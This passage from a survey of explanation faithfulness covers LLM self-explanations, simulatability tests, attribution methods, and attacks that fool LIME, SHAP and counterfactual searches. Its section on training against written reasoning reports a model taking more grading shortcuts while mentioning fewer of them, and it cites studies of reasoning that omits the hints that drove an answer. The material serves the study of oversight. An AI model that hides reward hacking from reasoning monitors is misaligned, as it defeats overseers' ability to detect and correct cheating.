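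Their distance measure averages the changes in all the features, each as a fraction of that feature's range. An edit's excess distance is how much farther it is from the original input than the nearest input with the other answer. In the loan example, clearing all four marks moves the record a distance of 1, and the nearest approved record is 0.25 away, so the excess distance is 0.75.

The models wrote two edits for every input, one when told to make any edit that would change the answer and one when told to make the smallest such edit.

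| | Any edit | Smallest edit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid edits on the income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Edits that were exactly minimal, average of all models and tasks | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance of o3's valid edits on house prices | 0.42 | 0.01 |

When the models were free to make any edit, they tended to make extreme ones. To turn a house into one worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) 46% of the time. When asked for the smallest edit, models usually changed too little to change the answer. The few edits that worked were close to minimal, mainly because those inputs were already near the point where the answer changes. No model found the exact minimum for more than 32% of inputs on any task.

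The explanations with edits too small to change the model's output are the more dangerous ones. A patient who hears that slightly lower blood pressure would have changed the model's assessment may act on this, and cannot tell from the explanation that it is false.

### Why the models missed

The wording of a question can shift a language model's decision boundary, but this does not explain most of Llama 3.3's invalid edits. When the model was asked the income question in 50 different wordings, its answers varied only near the boundary, and 91.4% of its invalid edits remained invalid under every wording.

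Difficulty with the distance formula can't be the main reason either. Given four candidates, o3 always picked the one closest to the original, and two DeepSeek reasoning models did so at least 98% of the time. Yet their edits were no better overall than those of models that often got the distances wrong.

The DeepSeek models also write out their reasoning. In 30 examples from the larger one, the researchers found that the reasoning compared distances correctly but never considered how the model itself would classify the edited house. The model wrote as though another model, which it couldn't consult, made the decision. Telling it to predict its own answer to each candidate raised valid edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and many of the predictions were wrong.

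The researchers point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. This seems a likely cause, though the experiments don't test it. The newest model in the study was o3, from 2025, so the numbers may not hold for later models.

### Edits to ordinary text

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran the three-step procedure on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. They compared ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters. Across this range, the share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by an average of 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. This trend can't continue indefinitely, since the about six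 doublings from 1 billion to 70 billion would already add more than 70 points.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues state that smaller models produced valid edits more often, but many of their own figures contradict this. The larger Llama model's edits were valid 67% of the time on the income task and 90% on the yes-or-no decisions, compared with 6% and 33% for the smaller one. The larger Gemma model also did better than the smaller one on both tasks. Only the Mistral models fit the claim. The boundary study found no clear link with general ability, but its smallest model already had 27 billion parameters, so size may matter mostly among small models.

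Kalyvas and colleagues also used datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each answer, and measured what share of a model's changes fell on those words. Larger models scored higher on this measure too, so the edits that work are often the ones people find sensible.

Prompting can make explanations look better while making them less faithful. In one condition, the model had to name the key evidence for its answer and then edit only that evidence. The edits became smaller and matched the marked words better, but they changed the model's answer less often. Leaving the original question and answer in view while the model wrote its edit was the most reliable approach, performing best in 12 of 20 comparisons. The earlier conversation therefore helps the model write the edit, even though it can distort the judgement afterwards.

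In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models a harder task based on 150 questions from American medical exams. They chose a wrong answer to each question and asked for the smallest realistic change to the patient's case that would make that answer right. For one question, MedGemma had to change the case so that the correct dose of the blood thinner heparin was 3,000 units instead of 1,500. It raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which works because the dose is proportional to weight. For another, GPT-4o mini had to change the case so that a different finding was the most specific for the patient's bowel disease. It changed the patient from a man to a woman and then gave the same answer as before.

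Only 228 of the 900 edits (25.3%) succeeded. We can't compare this directly with the other results, because an edit also failed if an automated judge found it implausible or too extensive. Some of the chosen answers may also have been impossible to reach with a small change. And what would make another answer correct is a medical question, so a model could fail because it lacked information about the disease, even if it could predict its own response.

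### Explanations that help predict other decisions

Most self-explanations give reasons instead of an edited input. Harry Mayne, who led the boundary study, also worked on a more favourable test of these. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Another language model, the predictor, sees a question, the explained model's answer and a similar question. It guesses the answer to the similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the share of correct guesses without the explanation and A₁ the share with it, the normalized simulatability gain is

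(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

This is the proportion of the predictor's errors that the explanations remove. It is 1 if they make every guess correct, 0 if they don't help, and negative if they make the guesses worse.

Suppose ten other records each differ from the refused applicant's in one or two facts. Without an explanation, an observer guesses that the loan model would still refuse if one mark were removed but approve if two were. The model then outputs the explanation, "I refused because of the short history combined with high card use." The observer now predicts approval whenever either of these is gone, and refusal otherwise.

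| Change to the record | Number of records | Model's decision | Guess without explanation | Guess with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long history only, or low card use only | 2 | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| No late payment only, or few inquiries only | 2 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| No late payment and few inquiries | 1 | Approve | Approve | Refuse |
| Any other two changes | 5 | Approve | Approve | Approve |

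The explanation raises the number of correct guesses from eight to nine out of ten, so the gain is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. It corrects two errors but introduces a new one because it omits the effect of the other two marks. If the explanation had cited only the late payment, and the observer had predicted approval exactly when there was no late payment, only four guesses would have been correct and the gain would have been −2.

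Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Google has since released Gemini 4, so the results don't cover the latest models. They took 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each of seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and income. The questions in each pair were based on real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd or incoherent cases that automatic editing can produce. Each model's explanations removed between 11% and 37% of prediction errors, averaged over five predictors.

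The averages don't show how often an explanation misled every predictor. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model and between about 6% and 9% for the leading models. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a driverless car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

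On the income questions, explanations were more often misleading when the similar person had a different education or occupation, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. Models did not generally seem to be hiding their biases. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to describe how they used the most relevant features. However, moral dilemmas had the lowest average gain, at 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes.

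Some of the remaining errors arose because models did not always answer the same question the same way. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would score only 78% for one Qwen model and 91% for one Gemma model. Both models' explanations scored about 35%, so inconsistency explains only part of the gap.

### Self-knowledge

An explanation might help a predictor even if it contains no information about the model that wrote it. For example, an explanation that chest pain suggests heart disease may help only by stating a medical fact that both models use. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the percentage of the predictor's errors that each kind of explanation removed.

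| Family of the explained model | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations were better than another model's, even when the other model was more capable. Mayne and colleagues attribute this advantage to privileged self-knowledge. Some of it could come from the private reasoning that many models write before they answer, but the Gemma models had an advantage without writing any.

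The other models' explanations achieved roughly 90% of the same gain, however, so most of the benefit came from something an outsider could also provide. The remaining advantage may not come from a model examining its own computation either. A model that has learned to treat cholesterol as more important than age will probably decide accordingly and say the same if asked about heart disease in general. Its explanation would match its decisions better than an outsider's would, because both depend on what it has learned about the subject. Comparing self-explanations with the model's general account of the subject, written without seeing the case, would help distinguish these possibilities.

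### Why these results are compatible

The boundary study and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* test different kinds of knowledge, so their results only seem to contradict each other. Finding a minimal edit requires knowing exactly where the model's answer changes, but an explanation can help a predictor by conveying roughly which features matter and in which direction. A model could write the loan explanation in the example, which had a gain of 0.5, and still wrongly predict that removing the late payment would have been enough.

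The measures also differ in what counts as failure. A counterfactual edit is either valid or not, whereas a 30% gain counts as a success even though the predictor still makes 70% of its original errors. Someone who receives a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the helpful ones. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average like theirs may not be enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

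Collecting many self-explanations seems worthwhile for a developer who wants a general picture of how a model decides. But a specific claim made to the refused applicant, such as "with low card use I would have approved you", could be false. The bank can easily check the claim by running the model on the changed application in a new conversation, and it should do so before sending the letter.

### Reasoning written before the answer

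Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this reasoning as input when writing the answer, so it is not a post-hoc explanation. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) distinguishes whether the answer depends on the written reasoning from whether the reasoning discloses the factors that drove the answer. An answer can depend on reasoning that omits those factors, so writing the reasoning first does not guarantee that it is faithful.

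Researchers often test disclosure by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint such as "I think the answer is (A)". If the model switches to A, the hint almost certainly influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. Turpin and colleagues used this kind of test in 2023 and found that the reasoning often didn't mention what had changed the answer and gave other grounds for it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied similar tests to models trained specifically to reason at length. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) summarises this and related work as showing that such models disclose more than earlier ones but still leave things out.

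A hint test can prove that a model's reasoning is unfaithful, but passing it is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the reasoning might mention the hint and still misdescribe everything else. Mayne and colleagues add that the test works only if the model follows the hint. Better models do so less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. The researchers quote Anthropic's 2025 admission that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning is faithful. Their own measure doesn't depend on misleading the model, and it led to the same conclusions when they gave the predictors the written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for users.

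### Training on the written reasoning

Developers want to use written reasoning to catch models that cheat, for example by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. If a model mentions such a shortcut in its reasoning, developers could penalise it during training. But the model might then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), uses an existing training run to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. During that run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

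If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the reasoning fell only from about 89 to 80, while the number not mentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the wording would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was one small run, and Google didn't use it for any released model. But in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the change. Disclosure may also fail without this kind of training, because some models can already control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng reports that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any current model.

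### Training models to explain themselves

Training can also reward explanations for being accurate, but nobody has a collection of correct explanations to train on, because which explanation is correct depends on the model. Doi and colleagues produced approximate ones with a form of the erasure method described earlier. They hid each word of a text in turn and measured how much this lowered the probability of the model's answer.

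The model had to explain its answer by naming the most influential word, copying the text with that word hidden, or replacing that word so that the answer would change. For "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, the three explanations would be "hate", the sentence without "hate", and "I love waking up early".

They trained two Tulu 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on 50,000 such explanations at a time. An explanation counted as faithful if hiding or replacing the word changed the model's answer in a separate conversation. The table gives the percentage of the larger model's explanations that were faithful before and after training.

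| Form of explanation | Short social media posts | Pairs of sentences | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14% → 26% | 18% → 30% | 19% → 28% |
| Hide the word | 11% → 20% | 32% → 31% | 15% → 27% |
| Replace the word | 30% → 60% | 24% → 19% | 5% → 42% |

Most scores improved, some greatly, but most explanations still failed the test in all but one case. One reason is that there may be no single word that can change the answer. Even the explanations used for training passed only 30% to 44% of the time on the social media posts. Hiding one word at a time also misses words that matter only together, as the late payment and the inquiries do in the refused loan.

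Doi and colleagues also trained the models on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations. This rarely made the explanations more faithful and often made them less so, which suggests that the improvement didn't come merely from practice at the tasks.

The training carried over only partly to other tasks. A model trained to name important words in social media posts also became better at naming them in the other two tasks, by 7 and 4 percentage points. Models trained to hide or replace words did poorly on tasks they had not been trained on. Training on one form of explanation did improve others. On the social media posts, for example, a model trained only to name words also became better at hiding and replacing them.

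Doi and colleagues argue that the models had not merely learned a trick for doing well on the test, because the trained model picked different kinds of words for different tasks, such as "hate" in social media posts and "Iraq" or "Google" in news articles. But a model that had learned to pick whichever word usually matters in a task would do the same without any self-knowledge. A stronger test would be to train one model on explanations derived from another model's answers. If that worked just as well, the improvement would have little to do with self-knowledge.

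Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding models for explanations that help others predict their behaviour. Unlike direct pressure on the written reasoning, this would reward a model for mentioning a shortcut, at least if the shortcut changed its answers to some of the similar questions used to test the predictions. A model could still leave out anything those questions didn't test without losing reward.

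## How a post-hoc explanation can misrepresent the model

An explanation calculated from a model's outputs can still misdescribe the model, even though it doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. Some errors are unintended results of how the method works. Others occur because whoever built the model or chose the method wanted a particular explanation.

### A straight line in place of the model

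LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is one of the most popular explanation methods. It fits a surrogate that imitates the model near one input:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. For tabular data, LIME adds random noise to each feature.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that gets smaller with distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model, which gives each feature a fixed number of points, to the outputs for the weighted copies.

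The points are the explanation. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the last step as finding the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model and x′ is a copy of the input, with weight π(x′). Ω(g) grows with the number of features g uses, which keeps the explanation short. KernelSHAP has the same form, but its weights make the result equal the Shapley values.

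We can fit such a surrogate to the small loan model's score, using all sixteen records and leaving out Ω. We multiply a record's weight by a fixed fraction for each fact that differs from the refused applicant's record.

| Fraction per difference | Short history, high card use (each) | Late payment | Inquiries | Constant | Correct decisions, one change away | Correct decisions, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
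| 1 (equal weights) | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −1 | 0 of 4 | 12 of 16 |
| 1/4 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.5 | −2.56 | 2 of 4 | 14 of 16 |
| 1/9 | 3.6 | 3 | 2.5 | −3.24 | 4 of 4 | 16 of 16 |

With equal weights, the surrogate's score is off by 1 point on every record and accounts for 85% of the variation in the real score. But it predicts the wrong decision for all four of the records nearest to the applicant's, which score within a point of the cut-off. It predicts an approval without the late payment and a refusal with low card use. The model adds 4 points only when a short history and high card use occur together, which a linear model can't represent.

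Giving nearby records more weight corrects the decisions here, but it also changes the ranking. The late payment ranks first in the top row and third in the others, although the model is the same. With a large model and random copies, a very narrow weighting gives only a few copies much weight, so the explanation can vary from run to run.

The last surrogate gets all sixteen decisions right but misrepresents how the model reaches them. It adds 3.6 points for a short history regardless of the applicant's card use, whereas the model adds either 4 points or none, depending on card use.

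A surrogate may even use different inputs from the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that doesn't. Rudin, who is a critic of COMPAS, thinks that conclusion went further than the surrogate could support.

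### Inputs the model never meets in use

Adding noise to every feature produces records unlike those of real people. When Slack and colleagues plotted real defendants from the COMPAS data alongside LIME's altered copies, the two groups were clearly different. A dishonest company could exploit this with a program that uses a biased classifier for inputs that look real and a harmless one for inputs that look artificial. Because LIME and SHAP (the standard software for Shapley values) mostly test the program on artificial inputs, their explanations would mostly reflect the harmless classifier.

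Slack and colleagues tried this with classifiers that decided entirely by race or, in the German credit data, by gender. The harmless classifier used a decoy feature instead. For the German data this was the loan rate as a percentage of income, and otherwise it was an invented feature unrelated to race. The table shows how often the attack kept the sensitive feature from ranking first in the explanation.

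| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% |
| Violent crime in American communities | 100% | 100% |
| German credit | 91% | 85% |

When the harmless classifier combined two decoys, the figures for SHAP fell to 67% on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data. Shapley values must add up to a fixed total, and when no single feature dominates, they tend to spread that total over several features.

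The programs built to produce misleading LIME explanations made the same decisions as the biased classifier on every real test case. The explanations correctly described how the programs behaved on altered copies of those cases, but not how they decided the real ones, so a reader who took them to be about the real decisions would have been completely wrong.

The programs in the SHAP tests matched the biased classifier on 91% of COMPAS cases, 80% of German credit cases and 75% of the crime data. They differed from it only when they mistook a real case for an artificial one and used the harmless classifier. In those cases the decoy determined the output, so an explanation that named it was true.

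An auditor with the real decisions could have caught these programs without LIME or SHAP by counting outcomes by race. In the COMPAS experiment, the programs built to mislead LIME gave every black defendant one prediction and everyone else the other. The programs built to mislead SHAP split the groups less completely, but still obviously. The attack is more worrying when the bias is partial and the groups also differ in legitimate ways, because a count can't separate the bias from the legitimate differences.

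### Defences against the attack

The attack depends on recognising artificial inputs. Slack and colleagues measured how well it did this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections. LIME's explanations held up until the F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed abruptly. SHAP's began to worsen at about 0.45, but only gradually. Changing LIME's weighting made no difference. Programs built to mislead LIME did not mislead SHAP.

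This suggests combining the two methods. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated the COMPAS attack with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combined score identified the bias more than 80% of the time until the F1 score reached about 0.75, after which its detection rate fell more gradually than that of LIME alone.

The test was lenient because, as Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge, the programs had been built to mislead LIME or SHAP, not the combination. Multiplying the scores can also hide a bias that SHAP has found. In one example from the original attack, LIME's score for race went from −0.42 to 0, and multiplying 0 by SHAP's score still gives 0.

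Testing the model on more realistic inputs would address the cause. The conditional Shapley values described earlier are meant to do this, but they can give credit to features the model doesn't use.

### Scores that follow the picture

An explanation can also reflect the input more than the model even when nobody is trying to hide anything. In the watermark experiment described earlier, Clark and colleagues found that whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area. Whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%. The importance maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which doesn't involve a model.

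The watermark's importance also fell substantially when Clark and colleagues stored bright areas as small numbers instead of large ones. This may be partly because some of these methods multiply the model's slope by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a reference input, usually all zeros. A bright pixel stored as a large number can then score high even if the model is not very sensitive to it.

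Saliency maps that highlight edges are easy to believe because edges tend to coincide with objects. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for a photograph of a husky, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other of the evidence for "transverse flute". Researchers often publish only the map for the correct label, so readers can't make this comparison.

### Similar people, different advice

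Searches for counterfactual inputs can also be manipulated. The methods of Wachter and colleagues and of Mothilal and colleagues can start from the person's own record and get stuck before reaching the nearest counterfactual.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, trained networks to exploit this weakness. When the search started from unaltered records, it found equally distant counterfactuals for two groups, so an auditor would conclude that the model treated them alike. But if the owner made a small, fixed change to the favoured group's records, the search found much closer counterfactuals for that group. In one example, changing a man's age by half a year was enough.

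The next table gives the average distance from the original record to the counterfactual for the crime data, where the disadvantaged group is majority-black communities.

| Search method | Disadvantaged group | Favoured group | Favoured group after the small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, favouring fewer changes | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Guided by typical examples | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
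| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

The advice became between 2 and 20 times easier to follow, though only about 2 times easier on German credit data. The manipulated networks were at most about 3 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary one, so their accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

Each counterfactual can be valid in such a case, but the suggestion that no smaller change would work is false. The last column gives distances from the unaltered records, so a smaller change was already available and the ordinary search missed it.

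Slack and colleagues tested three defences on the crime data, using the search of Wachter and colleagues. Adding random noise to the starting point worked best, reducing the advantage from 20 times to 1.2 times. Starting from a completely random point left an advantage of 4.3 times. Adding noise also lowered the accuracy of the manipulated network to 75%, compared with 81% for an ordinary network. An honest lender would avoid this loss of accuracy, since it can add noise to the search without changing the model.

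Leaving some of the 99 features out of the search also defeated the manipulation, with little effect on accuracy, though the search then can't recommend changes to those features. Using a network a quarter of the size reduced the advantage, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%, a loss that an honest owner would also have to accept. If the model is small enough, an exact solver is a better safeguard than any of these because it can prove that no smaller change exists.

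### What the scores leave open

Some limits remain even if everyone is honest and the software has no errors. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves such a limit for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from the reference input to the actual one.

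Completeness and linearity are both among the conditions for Shapley values given earlier. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the reference, and linear if its scores for a sum of models are the sums of its scores for each model. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

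Suppose someone uses a feature's score to predict whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the model's output. According to the theorem, in the worst case, the rate of correct answers for models where the output would rise plus the rate for models where it would fall can't exceed 1. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so in the worst case the score is no better than guessing.

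In an example with one feature, model A returns x and model B returns 3x − 2x². Both return 0 at the reference, x = 0, and 1 at the actual input, x = 1, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 1 for both. But if x rises to 1.1, A's output rises to 1.1 and B's falls to 0.88. The score depends only on the outputs at 0 and 1, so the model could do almost anything just beyond 1. Linearity extends the problem to models with many features, because a model can be a sum of functions like these, one for each feature.

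The theorem leaves several ways to answer the question:

- If the model is known to be linear, the score reveals the slope, provided the feature differs from its reference value.
- For a very small change, the slope at the input is enough. The slope is not a complete attribution, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.
- For a larger change, anyone with access to the model can run it on the changed input. A single run at 1.1 distinguishes A from B.

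Bilodeau and colleagues advise that, once someone has defined the task precisely, running the model repeatedly can work better than many more complex attribution methods. They apply their theorem to the model's local behaviour, to finding misleading features and to recourse.

The result concerns the worst case, so scores may still be informative about the models people actually train. It also doesn't make the scores false. A score of 1 correctly measures how far the output has moved from the reference, but it is a mistake to read it as a prediction about some other change. The refused applicant could make this mistake with the Shapley values for the loan score, which are 3 for the late payment and 2 for high card use. Despite the smaller value for card use, lowering card use would reduce the score by 4, more than removing the late payment would.

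### Rankings that change with retraining

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove a different limit, for features that are correlated and equally useful. If a lender's data contain two such features, one trained model may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate one mostly on the second. Rankings that are true of each model must then put the features in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same after retraining must therefore either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied.

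Caraker and colleagues found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging importance scores across at least 25 models trained from different random starting points, and reporting a tie when the averages don't clearly differ.

This is good advice for a scientist who wants to know which features matter in the data, or for a regulator assessing a lender's general method. It is less suitable for the refused applicant, whose decision came from one model. If that model relied on income and barely used the ratio of debt to income, an average that gives the two equal importance misdescribes the decision. The unstable ranking is faithful to the model here, though it would be a mistake to assume that it also holds for next year's model.

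### Methods that disagree

Different methods can also explain the same model output differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

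Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods. For a network trained on COMPAS data, which had only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. For a news classifier, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than 10% of the top eleven words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

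Not all of this disagreement is error. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. We would expect this if the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to a feature and the second measures how much the feature's current value contributed. In the loan model, the late payment has the highest Shapley value for the score and is tied for the lowest for the decision, and both values are correct.

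People who use these methods seldom treat them as answering different questions. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to another 25 people, from universities and companies, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. This may reduce confusion for users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that the explanations are accurate if the model was trained to produce that agreement.

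A lender can exploit the disagreement. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers situations in which the explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests. Since no explanation is uniquely correct, the provider can find one that the recipient can't contest, and needn't attack any particular method to do so. A bank that would rather discuss late payments than its policy on credit history could report Shapley values for the score, and a bank with the opposite preference could report them for the decision. Choosing between two respectable methods looks like ordinary practice, whereas the hidden second classifier in the earlier attack would leave evidence in the bank's code.

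### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin concludes from problems like these that people should stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions and build interpretable models instead. Rudin's central argument is that explanations "must be wrong" for some inputs, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would equal it and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is wrong for one case in ten and nobody knows which, people can't trust it in any particular case.

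This argument is convincing for what Rudin means by an explanation, which is a surrogate, a separate model that is supposed to reproduce most of the original's behaviour. In the loan example, the surrogate with equal weights fails on exactly the records the applicant would ask about. The surrogate that gets all sixteen decisions right could replace the original, at least if the bank needs only the decisions.

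But an explanation can be true of the model without copying it. "With low card use, the model would have approved you" is a true claim about one other record. "A short history, high card use and a late payment were enough for a refusal, whatever the number of inquiries" is also true, and covers two records. Both statements leave out most of what the model does, but that doesn't make them false. A valid counterfactual or an exact sufficient set is therefore not unfaithful just because it differs from the model.

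Rudin accepts something very similar for interpretable models. In one example, a lender's model refuses a loan if any one of a long list of conditions holds, such as at least four bad past trades. The lender only has to show the applicant the condition that applied, which Rudin calls "a defining reason" for the refusal. That condition is a sufficient set, and it leaves out the rest of the list. If a solver proves the same kind of statement about a neural network, the statement is just as true, but the applicant has to trust the bank or an auditor instead of checking it against a published list. For large networks, solvers usually can't prove such statements, or can prove them only for slight changes to the input.

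Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the best one depends on what is easiest for the applicant, not because they are false. The lender doesn't know what is easiest, and it may change as the applicant tries to follow the advice. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it applies to interpretable models too. The small loan model is fully transparent, and there are still three minimal changes to choose from. Publishing the model would let applicants choose for themselves.

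Some of Rudin's other reasons hold even if the explanations are true. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, which is hard if they can't see what the score already includes. COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, most forms will contain at least one mistake. A true explanation of a single score would not solve either problem, but a short public formula would make both easier to manage.

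### Whether interpretable models are as accurate

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, and cites several comparisons. Three rules based on age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS. In a 2018 competition to explain a black-box model of credit risk, Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and found no difference in performance. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and understanding the results helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions.

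Rudin believes that COMPAS is secret rather than complicated, and would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison with COMPAS therefore shows that secrecy and 130 inputs brought no gain in accuracy, but not that three rules can match a large neural network. For images, Rudin cites networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training photographs, and reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A reader can see which parts such a network compared, but not why it rated them as similar.

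Rudin also gives a general reason to expect that accurate interpretable models exist. A limited amount of data often allows many different models that predict almost equally well, and a large, varied collection of them probably includes a simple one. The unstable rankings that Caraker and colleagues found in 2026 arise when equally good models rely on different features, so they support the claim that many such models exist, but they don't show that any of them is simple.

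All of Rudin's comparisons date from 2019 or earlier, and none involves a language model. Nobody has an interpretable model that can do what a large language model does, so for those systems the choice is between imperfect explanations and none. For loans and bail, whether an interpretable model can match a black box is still open in each case, and measurement can settle it. Rudin's stronger proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend, because it requires no assumption about which model is more accurate and would show how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

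## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Anyone who can run a model can test an explanation of it, but only once they know what the explanation means. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that the main reasons were the late payment and the inquiries. This could mean several things, some of them true of the loan model and others false.

| Possible meaning | What the loan model does | True? |
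|---|---|---|
| Without these two marks, the model would have approved the loan | Scores 4 and approves | Yes |
| These two marks alone were enough for a refusal | Scores 5.5 and approves | No |
| Removing these two lowers the score more than removing any other two | Falls by 5.5, but by 7 without the short history and late payment | No |
| These two alone give a higher score than any other two | Scores 5.5, and at most 4 for any other pair | Yes |

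### A testing procedure

1. Write down the claim, including the output it concerns, the foil, and what stays fixed.
2. Choose comparison inputs on which the claim could turn out to be false.
3. Run the model on them.
4. Combine the results by a rule chosen in advance.
5. Report these choices along with the result.

The comparison inputs have to suit the claim. If the claim is that a short credit history, high card use and a late payment were enough for a refusal, the tester should keep those three fixed and vary the credit inquiries, the only input the claim does not specify. Changing the credit history would not test whether the three were enough.

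Whether an explanation passes can also depend on how the results are combined across records. Suppose an explanation claims that high card use adds 2 points to the score. Eight of the sixteen possible records have high card use. Removing it lowers the score by 4 points in the four records with a short history and doesn't change it in the other four. The claim passes if the test averages these results, since the average drop is 2 points, but fails if the test checks each record, since no record's score drops by 2.

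A tester who makes these choices after seeing the results can usually find a combination that the explanation passes, so the procedure requires the tester to set the rule in advance and finish with a report.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

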